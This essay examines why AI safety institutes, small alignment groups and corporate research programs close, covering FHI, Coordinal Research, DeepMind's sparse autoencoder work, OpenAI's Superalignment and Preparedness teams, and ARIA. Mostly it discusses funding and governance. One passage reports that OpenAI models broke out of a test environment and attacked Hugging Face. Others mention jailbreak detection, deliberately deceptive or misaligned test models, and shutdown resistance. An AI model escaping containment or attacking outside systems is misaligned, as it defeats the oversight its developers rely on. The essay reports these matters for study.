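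The freeze came before Cotton-Barratt's letter, FTX's collapse and the row over Bostrom's email, so none of them could have caused it. Bostrom says the university told him, when he asked, that the email had nothing to do with the closure. A commenter under the forum post *FHI has shut down yesterday*, who had contributed to an earlier review of FHI's position at Oxford, recalled that relations were "already highly dysfunctional" before the email came out. The scandals may still have driven away allies whom FHI needed to get the freeze lifted.

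### The failed rescue plans

FHI's senior staff spent years looking for a solution. They discussed hiring a chief executive to manage the institute while Bostrom directed the research, which would have dealt with most of Cotton-Barratt's complaints. They considered joining one of Oxford's colleges and held talks with the Faculty of Physics about moving there. They also thought about leaving the university.

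Ough gives only partial reasons why none of this happened. Staff suspected that the Faculty of Philosophy had sabotaged the move to Physics, but he offers no evidence beyond their suspicion. Hiring a chief executive would presumably have needed the faculty's permission. FHI also persuaded Open Philanthropy, its largest donor, to ask Oxford's vice-chancellor to give the institute more autonomy, but staff told Ough that the request was badly received.

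The institute then could not negotiate for seven months because Bostrom was suspended. His staff wanted to know what would happen to FHI, but the university told them this was a matter for the director, and it had forbidden him to speak to them.

Leaving Oxford was the one plan that did not depend on the faculty's goodwill, and the governance team had shown in 2021 that it could work. The staff hesitated because they valued their connection with the university. An Oxford address gives credibility to a group that studies human extinction or digital minds. In 2019 Bostrom could have moved about 40 people, if they had agreed to come. But by 2023 most of the younger researchers had left, so a move would have meant starting again with a few senior staff.

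Most of FHI's researchers stayed in the field after the closure and much of their work continued, but the team split up. Toby Ord, who had worked at FHI almost from the start, joined some former colleagues at Forethought, a nonprofit in Oxford with no ties to the university. Armstrong had co-founded a startup that is trying to build safe AI, and Sandberg joined a new institute in Stockholm.

### The Global Priorities Institute

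If FHI's informality ruined it, a more conventional institute in the same faculty should have done better, and the Global Priorities Institute (GPI), founded in 2018, did for a while. GPI studied how people can do the most good. It worked on some of the same topics as FHI, including risks from AI, and one of its philosophers studied how to design AI agents that do not resist being shut down. But it published steadily in peer-reviewed philosophy and economics journals and placed its trainees in leading economics departments. Before GPI closed, Ough named it as a comparable institute that had survived the faculty's bureaucracy and noted that it was "less zany" than FHI.

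The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) closed at the end of July 2025, fifteen months after FHI. The notice on its website gives no reason. GPI did not close because it had finished its work, since its research agendas still left substantial room for further work, according to the notice. Open Philanthropy gave GPI about £2.4 million for running costs sometime after February 2023, so GPI still had a major donor after FHI's troubles were well advanced. The grant does not show whether GPI had one in 2025.

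GPI's closure has no stated reason, so it supports more than one conclusion. The faculty may have lost patience with donor-funded institutes like GPI, however many papers they published, in which case better behavior would only have delayed FHI's closure a little. But GPI may equally have run out of money or lost its leaders. Either way, GPI is no longer evidence that FHI would have been safe if it had behaved more like an ordinary academic institute.

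### Whether FHI closed at the right time

The one consolation in Sandberg's report is that FHI "did not live past its time". He worries about organizations that lose their mission but keep using resources that newer ones could use better. But in *Thoughts at the End of an Era* (2024), a more personal essay, he wrote that FHI had closed too early. Bostrom told Ough that he wished he had "pulled the plug" in 2019 or 2020, when rules and restrictions were multiplying, and that the closure was a relief.

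Sandberg and Bostrom disagree less than they seem to, because Sandberg is asking whether the research was still worth doing and Bostrom is asking whether it was still worth doing at Oxford. In its last four years, FHI helped to write a report on Britain's resilience to extreme risks and began a program on whether AI systems might be conscious, a topic then as neglected as AI safety had been in 2005. This is good reason to think that FHI still had a purpose, but its staff was shrinking and a freeze kept it from spending its own money. An independent institute with the same people and donors would probably have achieved more. Bostrom's date therefore looks right if closing FHI would have meant moving the team elsewhere, but Sandberg has the better argument if it would have meant disbanding the team.

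Bostrom may have meant the latter. He told Ough that he was now a free man and in no hurry to put his chains back on. Around the time of the closure, he wrote on his website that there was now much broader support for this kind of research and that FHI had "basically served out its purpose". On that view, FHI resembled the March of Dimes, which had to find a new cause because the old one had gone so well. But FHI was already coming to an end when he wrote this, and he may have been making the best of it.

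Sandberg's remark also credits FHI for a closure that the faculty, not FHI, decided on. FHI was unusually good at ending projects, but its staff spent its last years trying to keep the institute open. It had also continued past its original three-year term, because the Martin School extended the funding.

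## Do small alignment groups close because their ideas failed or because money ran out?

FHI had money that Oxford would not let it spend, whereas a group of two or three people has almost no reserves, so one refused grant can close it. This might be useful if donors refuse money mainly to groups whose ideas have failed, because small groups will then seldom continue after their ideas have failed, as MIRI's savings allowed it to do.

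The leaders of four small groups have published accounts that allow a rough test. Only one group had learned that its main idea was wrong. The other three had no negative result and closed partly because they lacked money.

### Coordinal Research

Ronak Mehta, who has a doctorate in machine learning, decided in the fall of 2024 to leave an engineering job for AI safety. He joined Catalyze Impact, an incubator that helps people find co-founders for safety organizations, and in early 2025 he teamed up with Jacques Thibodeau, an independent safety researcher. They expected AI to do much of the work of research, and expected AI companies to use it to make their models more capable. They wanted safety researchers to have equally good tools at least as soon.

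Coordinal Research planned a platform on which a researcher could ask, for example, to repeat a published experiment with one change. The system would set up a cloud computer, write the code, run the experiment and return a report with a record of its steps for a person to check. In its 2025 pitch on the funding site Manifund, Coordinal gave itself three months to make its tools available to safety researchers and start answering open questions other people had posed. The founders were confident that this would win over larger funders in the same three months.

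They spent much of the first half of 2025 applying for grants and won none. In April a funder who had turned both of them down reconsidered, after Mehta spent about three hours on a single email. With some help from others, they raised $125,000.

They also had to decide whether to be a charity or a company. Thibodeau hoped a startup could bring new money into the field (*What Makes an AI Startup "Net Positive" for Safety?*, Thibodeau, 2025), but for two months they had been moving toward a nonprofit. Mehta eventually got tired of the question and registered a company in a day. In an update on Manifund, Mehta told donors the money they had given through the site was now an investment. If someone bought the company, Manifund would pass its share of the proceeds back to the donors' accounts.

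The founders ran workshops, began work on a product for overseeing AI agents, and in September joined an accelerator run by Fifty Years, the fund that had led the first investment in Elicit. There they found that investors in AI safety mostly wanted security products, and that a startup had to give up much of its safety aim to raise a lot of money. Mehta and Thibodeau parted in October. Mehta found a new co-founder in November, and they parted in late January 2026. Mehta describes both separations as friendly and correct, but each took time and legal work.

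Working alone, Mehta made a last push on two things. One was RE-Bench, a set of seven AI research engineering tasks from METR. A score of 0 matches the solution an agent starts with, and a score of 1 matches an expert's reference solution. In a month, with about $30,000 of computing, he raised his system's average score from 0.547 to 1.624, using Claude Sonnet 4, which was no longer new. On six of the seven tasks, every run produced real results, without technical faults or cheating.

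The other was the app. In mid-February Mehta showed it to a friend, who could not work out how to use it. Mehta was burned out by then and decided to continue only if someone paid for it. Coefficient Giving was interested in an organization that could automate research replication, and asked him for a budget. He proposed $1 million for a year, to cover three engineers or researchers, some contractors, a part-time operations chief and $250,000 of computing. In April Coefficient Giving declined, citing too little research experience. Nobody works at the company now, though it still has its code, cloud credits and agreement with the investors.

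### What stopped it?

AI companies had overtaken much of the product. Mehta built his first system before Anthropic released Claude Code, a coding agent that soon did the same job. His tool for managing several agents at once is now more or less a feature of Claude Code. The pitch on Manifund had listed four ways the project could fail: models might be too weak, computing might cost too much, researchers might not adopt the tools, or the tools might speed up the wrong kind of research. It described better models as an advantage because they would improve the platform. Better models did improve it, but they also gave researchers less reason to use it.

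That doesn't mean automated research was a bad idea, and the benchmark results suggest that it partly worked. But the results are weaker than they look. Mehta left out outliers, tuned the system on the same tasks he scored it on, and got some of the gain by fixing faults in his own setup. Only three tasks scored well above the reference solution. If the other four scored about 1, those three must have averaged about 2.5. RE-Bench also tests general AI engineering rather than safety research, and newer models match or beat his scores.

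Better evidence came three months after the refusal, when Resolution, a new organization that will use AI to automate part of alignment research, published *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. Of that grant, $52 million depends on hiring and on how much computing the group needs. The grant took six weeks from the first conversation, while Mehta's talks with the same funder had lasted about four months, over a budget less than a hundredth of the size. Resolution has well-known researchers who will do the research themselves, so its grant doesn't prove Coefficient Giving was wrong about Coordinal. But the grant makes it unlikely that Coefficient Giving turned Mehta down because it thought the research direction had failed.

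Coefficient Giving was not short of money either. It committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. It also expects to keep refusing many good proposals. Coordinal ran out of money because Coefficient Giving and several other donors did not select it, which was a judgment, apparently about the team rather than its ideas.

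Mehta blames himself for much of what went wrong. He was founder, researcher and cloud engineer at once, work he estimates would have cost close to $1 million a year at industry rates. He built the software for himself and showed it to almost nobody because he rarely thought it was ready. More money would have solved the staffing problem, but it might have made him even less likely to show people the software.

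Mehta had all but stopped in February, two months before the refusal, and by April he was too tired to argue. A grant might have formally revived the company, but he probably no longer wanted to run it. The damaging shortage was in 2025, when a year of salaries might have got the benchmark results out while they were still impressive. Even then, the companies would probably have caught up with the platform within months. Being overtaken seems to be why the platform could not last, while lack of money and exhaustion explain more about when Mehta gave up.

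### Can a grant be too small?

Mehta suspects that small grants can be worse than none, because a grant well below what the task needs keeps a founder trying without paying for the work.

He estimated costs of nearly $1 million a year, so $125,000 would have covered six or seven weeks. He says that more than half of such a sum goes on computing and contractors, and that the rest can't pay two San Francisco Bay Area salaries for more than six months. He was living partly on savings. The work also took more than a year of a skilled engineer's time, which was worth more than the funder's money but wouldn't appear in the funder's accounts.

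By his figures, the benchmark work cost about a quarter of the $125,000 investment, and he thinks he should have done it six to ten months earlier, instead of saving money and building the platform. So the investment was too small for the platform but large enough for a test that could have attracted a funder or shown him that he should stop.

Other small grants have turned out well. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* describes how $143,000 started Timaeus, a research group that later merged with Resolution. Another $7,200 paid for five weeks of Rob Long's research on AI consciousness, and he went on to found an organization that has raised more than $2 million. A $25,000 grant funded six months of Joseph Bloom's work on tools that are now common in interpretability. Manifund picked these successes for a fundraising appeal, so they don't show how often small grants fail. But Timaeus started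 with about as much money as Coordinal, so it is hard to blame Coordinal's outcome on the size of its funding alone.

The kind of work being funded seems to matter more. Long and Bloom each got research time that was worth having even if nothing followed, and they could stop without closing a company. A half-built platform is worth very little, so Mehta's warning applies best to projects with a high minimum cost. A funder unwilling to pay that cost could still fund one decisive test and set a date for deciding what comes next.

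### A startup whose idea did fail

Of the four, the Danish startup AISafety.com had the clearest negative result. In *Retrospective lessons from the failed alignment startup* (2023), Søren Elverlin describes how he and three colleagues planned to use GPT-3 to automate office work for companies in exchange for data useful for alignment research. In November 2021 they gave the startup a 20% chance of success. Elverlin put in about $55,000 of his own money and took no salary. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which made small grants to early projects, added $50,000.

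The research idea came from GPT-3's mistakes. If a customer needed delivery by a date that the normal procedure would narrowly miss, a human clerk who saw a large profit in the order would bend the procedure. The team could not get GPT-3 to do this. Elverlin thought this might show that language models in general could not reason strategically, which would have affected estimates of when they would become dangerous. Experiments with GPT-4 then suggested that GPT-3 had simply not been capable enough.

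The business was failing as well. One large company paid $1,300 a month for a preliminary project, which produced none of the data Elverlin wanted. The company then chose an internal system over the full version. Microsoft was also preparing to put language models into Office. Elverlin closed the business in April 2023, after 18 months.

The idea was wrong, and he said so. But he learned this largely because another company released a better model, and he also gave the lost customer and Microsoft as reasons for stopping. Nobody can tell whether he would have stopped because of the negative result alone if the customer had signed.

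Elverlin later reused the name for a new website. Its announcement, *AISafety.com*, presents a directory of courses, jobs and funders in the field, which he at first paid for himself. According to the site's *About us* page, it now runs on about $100,000 a year from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and pays one full-time and one part-time salary. Elverlin still leads it. He pivoted to the directory only after he had dropped both the research idea and the business.

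### Two groups that had no result to fail

Arkose and AI Safety Support helped people enter the field, so neither had a research direction that an experiment could refute. They are useful for comparison because they could close for lack of money without any negative research result.

Arkose held one-on-one calls with 311 machine learning professionals between December 2023 and June 2025 to interest them in safety research and suggest next steps. It reported that 78% of those who gave feedback said the call had accelerated their involvement. Only 52% gave feedback, so about 126 people said this. They answered immediately after the call, so the result is encouraging but weak evidence of whether they changed what they worked on. Over its last year, Arkose applied to every major funder of such work and got little or no explanation for the refusals. It could have tried to reshape its program to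 suit the funders, as theories of persistent organizations would predict, but it closed instead.

AI Safety Support offered newcomers coaching, advice and a newsletter. JJ Hepburn, who ran it, first announced only an indefinite pause and wrote that funding was part of the reason. A commenter thought lack of funding was the whole reason, but when another reader asked, Hepburn named both burnout and lack of funds. The organization had run out of money while waiting for a decision from the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF). By then, even if the LTFF had awarded the full grant, Hepburn would not have wanted to go through another round of fundraising.

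A few days after announcing the pause, Hepburn learned that the LTFF's decision had taken so long because the fund itself was low on money. It would already have rejected the application if the group had been below its usual standard. A donor who could have funded the group for a whole year had held back, assuming that the LTFF had enough money and must have some private concern.

The LTFF later closed too, but because its managers had other work they thought was more valuable. *Closing the LTFF* (2026) explains that they retired the name rather than hand it over because its reputation came from their judgment and a new team should earn its own.

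| Group | Causes its leader gave | Evidence that its rationale failed | What survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinal Research | Competing tools, overwork, too little money | Companies built similar tools, but automation partly worked | Code and a dormant company |
| AISafety.com | Lost customer, Microsoft, unpromising data | GPT-4 experiments contradicted the hypothesis | Code and a name for a new project |
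| Arkose | Lack of money | None | Lists of papers and opportunities, a database of researchers |
| AI Safety Support | Burnout, lack of money | None | A charity that supports other projects |

On this evidence, funding pressure readily closes small groups but is a poor way to identify the ones whose ideas have failed. Arkose's funders may still have had sound reasons for refusing that they didn't share, in which case nobody else could learn from the refusals.

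### Who writes these accounts

Each account comes from the person or group that failed, and a founder who will need another job or grant has a reason to blame money. Kibler, Mandl and colleagues, in *Attributes of legitimate venture failure impressions*, tested how the public judges entrepreneurs after a failure. Entrepreneurs kept the most legitimacy when they attributed the failure to outside causes they could not control. A funder's refusal is a convenient outside cause, especially since funders rarely answer in public. In *The Center for AI Policy Has Shut Down* (2025), an advocacy group admits to hiring mistakes but also faults funders for setting the bar unreasonably high.

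Admissions that make the writer look worse are more believable, because the writer usually has little to gain by inventing them. Mehta writes that ego stopped him from giving funders the numerical estimates they wanted, and Elverlin calls finding customers his weak point.

The larger problem is that some groups close without publishing an account. A group that suddenly loses its funding has a reason to write one, because it has staff to thank and supporters to inform, but three people who slowly stop believing in their idea can just take other jobs and may never settle on a date when the group ended. Money therefore probably causes a smaller share of closures than published accounts suggest. Accounts from exhausted founders are likely to be missing too. Hepburn posted a short notice because a longer one would probably never have got written, and explained more fully only when readers asked.

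Someone could check this by finding the silent groups and asking their founders. *Map of AI Safety v2* introduces a map of the field, hosted on Elverlin's site, that has a "graveyard" for discontinued projects. The graveyard is a good place to start, but it misses groups that stopped without the mapmakers noticing. In March 2026, for example, the map still listed Ought as a working research lab.

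## How do research programs end inside organizations that carry on?

A research program inside a larger body can end even more quietly than a small group can. A company or government agency only has to give a few people other work, and outsiders may not notice for months. Anyone who might continue the research needs to know what the program found, why it stopped and who has the work now. An organization can end a program quietly by publishing no final report, giving no reason for stopping or leaving no record of where the work went. Many endings are quiet in only one of these ways.

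### Google DeepMind and sparse autoencoders

A language model represents the text it reads as long lists of numbers, and few of them mean anything on their own. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild each list from a few entries in a large dictionary. Researchers hoped each entry would stand for one readable concept, such as violence or profanity. Google DeepMind's interpretability team worked on the method for years and released a free set of autoencoders for the company's Gemma 2 models.

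It was hard to know how well the method worked, because nobody has a list of a model's true concepts to check the dictionary against. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported on a more practical test. They reasoned that if autoencoders will one day help with hard problems, such as catching a deceptive model, they should already help with something measurable. So they tested whether autoencoders helped recognize harmful requests to a chatbot, including requests disguised by jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safeguards.

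The rival method was a linear probe, a simple classifier that multiplies each number in the model's internal list by a weight and adds up the results. It learns the weights from labeled examples. The autoencoder version could use only one or a few dictionary entries. The team expected the probe to do better on familiar data but thought the autoencoder might do better on unfamiliar data, because a classifier that relies on a few meaningful concepts is less likely to pick up accidental patterns.

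The team trained both on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from other datasets, with two jailbreaks that had not appeared in training. Some examples only looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters.

The linear probe scored 0.999 on the unfamiliar data, where 1 means that every harmful request ranks above every harmless one. A single dictionary entry could not fit the training examples. About 20 entries together did well on familiar data but distinctly worse on unfamiliar data, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Further training on chatbot conversations closed only about half the gap. The autoencoders also lost information. A linear probe given only their reconstruction of the model's numbers scored about 0.002 lower than usual on familiar test data, but 0.04 to 0.05 lower on unfamiliar data.

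Autoencoders did help the team find a flaw in its data. An entry that was very good at separating harmful from harmless requests turned out to respond to question marks, because only the harmless examples contained questions. The team corrected the data, which probably helped the linear probe as well, so the comparison is slightly unfair to the autoencoders.

The DeepMind team decided to give basic research on autoencoders lower priority "for the moment". This experiment alone would not have led it to do so, but other researchers had reported similar failures, the method had several known defects, and most of its successes came from rather contrived tasks. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simple methods could match autoencoders even at spotting flaws in datasets, though it did not rule out other uses. The two projects are not fully independent,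 because Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, worked on both.

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, challenged the team's reasoning in the comments, arguing that even a perfect autoencoder might not have beaten the linear probe. He thought the experiment tested whether classifiers generalize better when they depend on a few concepts, and that the result was evidence about interpretability as a whole more than about autoencoders. He would have preferred a test in which people read the dictionary entries and decide which ones the classifier may use. Nanda replied that many pieces of evidence had changed his mind, and that it was awkward to present his overall judgment alongside one experiment that had only contributed to it.

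Marks has a good point, and the team concedes in its report that it is now less sure what a perfect autoencoder should have achieved. But he could make it only because the team had published its setup, prediction and reasons. A researcher who agrees with him also knows which experiment to run next.

The team's new plans also included comparing different versions of a model and studying models that researchers had deliberately trained to deceive. In December 2025 it announced a wider pivot in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, away from reverse-engineering models and toward problems that bear directly on safety, with test tasks to measure progress. The team could change course this easily in part because its name and place in the company did not depend on autoencoders.

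Other researchers have continued to work on the method, and some are examining the same doubts. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which cites the DeepMind report, asks whether autoencoders beat random baselines, and *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) questions the tests used to compare them. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) proposes sparse coding, an older technique, as a more consistent way to find concepts. There is also plenty of applied work. An October survey, *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), cites papers on using autoencoders to steer a model's reasoning, strengthen its refusals and select training data. DeepMind's team had said that future work on autoencoders would be valuable, so this research does not contradict its decision.

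### OpenAI's Superalignment team

OpenAI launched its Superalignment team in July 2023 under its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment, Jan Leike. Like Ought, the team wanted to find a way for people to supervise systems much smarter than they are. According to OpenAI's announcement, the team would build an automated alignment researcher roughly as good as a human one, then use vast amounts of computing power to scale up its work. The team planned to check that this researcher was safe by automating the search for bad behavior and by deliberately training misaligned models to see whether its tests caught them. OpenAI promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years.

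OpenAI's Superalignment team lasted ten months. In May 2024 its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left within days of each other, and OpenAI told the remaining staff, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other jobs.

In resignation posts that Fortune (2024) quoted, Leike wrote that he had been disagreeing with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities for some time and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that about six people familiar with the team said it never got close to 20% and that OpenAI's executives routinely turned down its requests for extra chips. Sutskever had not worked at the company since November 2023, when he voted as a board member to fire Sam Altman, the chief executive, and then publicly regretted it. Most of Kahn's sources said the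 shortage got worse after that because the team had lost the only member with enough influence to argue for its share, but one said the problem had existed from the start.

OpenAI's promise was too vague for anyone to enforce. One source told Kahn that the team never learned whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little at first and most in the last year. Under the last reading, OpenAI could have given the team 1% for ten months without breaking the promise.

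OpenAI said it was integrating the team's work more deeply into its research teams and had begun doing so weeks earlier, according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024). The Decoder reported that John Schulman, another co-founder, took over Leike's role. By August he had left too, along with at least seven other safety researchers whom Fortune (2024) named. After these changes, an outsider would have had trouble finding out whom to ask about the fate of the automated researcher.

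The evidence suggests that the program ended because OpenAI withdrew support, rather than because the research direction failed. OpenAI published no result that counted against the plan, and the team's best-known paper described some success at getting a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. Kahn's sources said the team never ran its more ambitious experiments because it lacked the chips. The idea has also attracted new funding. Resolution's $160 million grant is for automating part of alignment research.

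OpenAI may, however, have sincerely judged that the team's approach was wrong. After Leike resigned, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that safety work needed rigorous testing and tight feedback. Kahn took them to mean that OpenAI would concentrate on models under development rather than on theories about future ones. But Altman and Brockman gave no evidence for such a judgment, and most of what outsiders know comes from people who had left or who spoke anonymously. OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions.

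### Later changes at OpenAI

OpenAI has since closed or reorganized other teams. In early 2026, it disbanded its mission alignment team, which had no research direction that could fail. The team had seven people, and its job was to promote the company's mission, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*.

The Preparedness team is a more useful case because people disagree about whether it ended. It assessed whether OpenAI's models could cause catastrophes and designed ways to contain them. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shut it down at the end of July, weeks after the company's models had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. OpenAI denied disbanding the team. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI preparedness team* that the two sides agree on the current arrangement, in which different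 senior staff lead the work on biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and all of them report to the head of safety.

The dispute is therefore about whether several people who work on separate subjects under one manager are still a team. The answer matters because somebody has to notice when two moderate risks add up to a serious one, and outsiders cannot tell from an organization chart whether anyone still does. Only weeks earlier, OpenAI had merged safety and research under a new vice president as its head of safety left (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*). OpenAI had also described the end of Superalignment as an integration. Spreading safety work across a company can improve the work by bringing researchers closer to the models, but it also makes it harder to see whether the work has shrunk.

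### The nonprofit that ARIA decided not to fund

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds ambitious research for the British government, changed its Safeguarded AI program much more openly. The £59 million program began in 2024. Under the original plan, a powerful AI system in a secure facility would design narrower systems, for example to control a power grid, and each would come with a mathematical proof that it met a safety specification. One part would build the tools for writing specifications and checking proofs, another would develop the machine learning to use those tools, and a third would try out the results in industry.

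ARIA wanted a new organization to do the machine learning. In June 2025, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025) invited proposals for a single £18 million grant to a British nonprofit. Companies and universities could apply only by creating a separate nonprofit with its own board. Applicants had to write a proposal of 30 to 50 pages and find at least £3.6 million from other funders. ARIA had already paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months on their proposals.

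ARIA stopped the selection shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), program director David Dalrymple explained that the last four or five leading models had all been more capable than he expected. He now thought general-purpose models would soon acquire many of the abilities the nonprofit was supposed to develop. When he told colleagues he would more likely than not reject every applicant, ARIA's chief technology officer asked why they didn't stop right away. Dalrymple had not realized he could, and both he and the chief executive quickly agreed to stop.

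The rationale for the nonprofit was out of date before the nonprofit existed. ARIA had anticipated this risk, and in its call it asked applicants to forecast how much of their progress would come from their own work and how much from general improvements in AI. It also asked how they would make features such as nonprofit status as permanent as possible, and how they would raise money after the program ended in 2027. If ARIA had signed a contract in late 2025, the new organization would have had a board, a staff and other donors, all chosen to help it last, but by Dalrymple's forecast it would have needed a different research plan almost immediately.

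Stopping early still meant that applicants had spent months on proposals nobody would fund, and that ARIA lost the organization that was going to maintain the program's software from 2027. His explanation also covers only half of the original case. ARIA wanted the nonprofit to set a new standard for governance and security as well as do machine learning, and better commercial models don't provide that standard.

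In 2026, ARIA announced on the program's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, that it would not hold the next funding round for industrial applications such as energy and supply chains. ARIA had hoped to demonstrate a safer way to offer powerful AI than a general-purpose chatbot, but companies were already releasing powerful AI openly, which ARIA described as "falsifying the hypothesis" behind the plan. Existing projects would run to their scheduled end. Dalrymple became an adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run the program from the start, took over as director.

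In May 2026 Ammann wrote in *Safeguarded AI* that ARIA had moved the £18 million to the tools, which AI agents would use to produce software with proofs of correctness, starting with cybersecurity. She gave two reasons for the change. AI was progressing quickly, and countries had become less likely to agree in time to deploy powerful AI only behind mathematical safeguards. Dalrymple had not mentioned the second reason in November, when ARIA still described its conviction in the program's vision as unchanged. The second reason is more damaging because the program loses much of its original purpose without an agreement, while faster AI changes who should do the work.

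### What a quiet ending costs

The table applies the three signs of a quiet ending to these programs.

| Program | Final report | Stated reason | Where the work went |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's autoencoder research | Yes, with detailed results | Yes | The team named its next projects |
| OpenAI's Superalignment team | No overall report | Only "integration" from the company | Other research teams, without details |
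| OpenAI's Preparedness team | None, and OpenAI denies that it ended | Disputed | Senior staff, divided by subject |
| ARIA's machine learning nonprofit | It never began work | Yes | The money went to tools |

All of these endings left some public record. An ending that left none would be hard to find and include in a table. Independent organizations often leave incomplete records too. Ought never reported on its promised follow-up experiments, and MIRI announced that its 2017 program had failed but kept the research private.

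Organizations mislead outsiders when they don't say why they ended a program, because programs end for different reasons. In a hypothetical set of 100 programs, 30 rest on ideas that would work. Budget cuts and reorganizations end 40 programs regardless of merit, including 12 with sound ideas. Researchers then test the other 60 and reject 37, including 2 sound ones by mistake. If every organization gave its reasons, an outsider would know that an idea dropped in a budget cut or reorganization has a 30% chance of working, and one rejected after testing about 5%. If none did, the outsider would see 77 ended programs and give each idea an 18% chance.

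That figure is wrong in both cases, because it makes the rejected ideas look worth another try and the abandoned ones look worse than they are. Repeating a failed experiment wastes money, but somebody eventually discovers the mistake. If everyone avoids a sound idea because an earlier team gave it up, the mistake may never be discovered.

Results can also be overlooked even when no one hides them. In the discussion of DeepMind's report, a researcher recalled finding in 2023 that linear probes were very good at classification, although they mostly relied on accidental patterns in the data. The finding appeared only as one figure in a paper on another subject. In 2025, DeepMind's team was surprised by how well linear probes worked. The 2023 group never tested autoencoders, so its result would not have settled how the two methods compare, but it might have led others to try linear probes sooner.

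### Why organizations say so little

An organization can have good reasons not to explain why a program ended. The program's leader may have been ill or managed people badly, and the organization can't say so without embarrassing someone. Technical details can also be dangerous or commercially valuable. ARIA's nonprofit was to work in a secure environment that prevented leaks even of algorithmic ideas, so if its research had failed, it might have been able to publish very little about why.

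Other silence mainly protects the organization. When Superalignment ended, OpenAI was requiring departing employees to sign agreements that let it take back their vested shares if they criticized the company or acknowledged that the clause existed. Altman said he had not known about the clause, that OpenAI had never used it and that the company was fixing its paperwork. Kahn's sources still insisted on anonymity because they feared losing their shares or their jobs.

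Fear may have increased again after OpenAI fired three safety researchers in October 2026. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that the dismissals had made their former colleagues afraid to speak. They were hardly neutral, and they acknowledged that other versions of events were circulating, but the employees they describe are the people who would know why a safety program ended.

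When a research program ends, often nobody is left to write an account of it. Superalignment's leaders had resigned, and its other members had new managers who wanted new work from them. DeepMind's team, by contrast, was still together under the same leader. It had a new direction to explain and hoped to persuade other researchers to make a similar change. It also reduced the work of writing an account by publishing a list of informal notes that it did not consider suitable for a paper.

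## Do grants to existing groups simply lapse?

A funder can end a research program by letting the grant lapse, whereas a company that ends one at least has to give the staff other work. This is why a skeptic about new organizations would rather test an idea by paying people who already have an employer.

Funders already support a good deal of alignment research through grants to existing groups. Open Philanthropy recommended $15.7 million for alignment projects on deep learning, including work by David Bau at Northeastern University, Surya Ganguli at Stanford and Samuel Bowman at New York University. In the first round of its Alignment Project, the UK's AI Security Institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions and funded 60, in fields including mathematics, economics and cognitive science. Many of these researchers had an established subject before the grant and could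 probably return to it.

### How a grant ends

Suppose a professor wins a three-year grant to test an alignment idea. The university pays most of the professor's salary, and the grant pays for a postdoctoral researcher and two doctoral students. About a year before the grant ends, the professor asks about a renewal. The funder declines or has already closed the program, so the professor starts applying to other funders. The postdoc, whose contract ends with the grant, starts looking for a job and may leave early, so the work slows down before the money runs out. The university finds the students some teaching or moves them to another grant. When the term expires, the professor returns to an older subject or picks one that another funder will support, and the lab's website may not change.

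Suppose the same grant went instead to a nonprofit with eight employees, no other donor and three months of reserves. The funder sends the same email, but the board has to find new money within weeks or close. Whether a grant "simply lapses" therefore depends less on its terms than on the recipient's other funding and reserves.

A funder can ease the end of its support with an exit grant, a final grant that gives the recipient time to find other money or close in good order. For a group that spends $2 million a year, a final $1 million covers six months at full spending or a year at half. The staff can use that time to finish papers and look for jobs. They may also find another donor, so the exit grant can keep the group alive. That can be a good outcome, because funders often leave a field for reasons that have little to do with any one recipient. Open Philanthropy stopped running its own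 criminal justice program in 2021 by turning it into an independent organization, Just Impact, with $50 million to start.

### Two programs that stopped taking applications

The US National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's university research outside medicine, ran an AI safety program with Open Philanthropy and a related foundation, Good Ventures. NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) offered $20 million over two annual rounds, including $5 million from Open Philanthropy. Smaller projects could get up to $800,000 over three years, and larger ones up to $1.5 million over four. In the first round, NSF gave $10.9 million to 11 projects. Among other projects, the grants funded Princeton researchers to build a system that would monitor robots and intervene when they became unsafe, and a Harvard team to look for mathematical assurances that systems like ChatGPT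 will not stray from their intended behavior.

NSF archived the program after its last proposal deadline in January 2024, but research it funded continues. CPS-VO, a website for researchers who work on computer-controlled physical systems, lists a second-round award that runs until September 2027, and nobody working on it lost a job when NSF stopped taking proposals.

NSF fixed the number of rounds before any of the research began, so the end of the program is no evidence about whether the research worked. The call defined success as future developers being able to explain informally why their systems were safe to deploy in unpredictable conditions, and to back the explanation with rigorous evidence. That aim is sensible but has no deadline, and the funding was bound to end long before anyone could tell whether the program had achieved it.

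OpenAI's grant program ended less tidily. *Superalignment Fast Grants* announced $10 million for outside research on aligning superhuman AI, in partnership with former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. Academic labs, nonprofits and individuals could apply for $100,000 to $2 million, and graduate students could apply for a one-year fellowship of $150,000, half for living costs and half for computing and research. At least half of the $10 million came from Schmidt's philanthropic organization, according to a comment under the forum post *OpenAI's Superalignment team has opened Fast Grants*.

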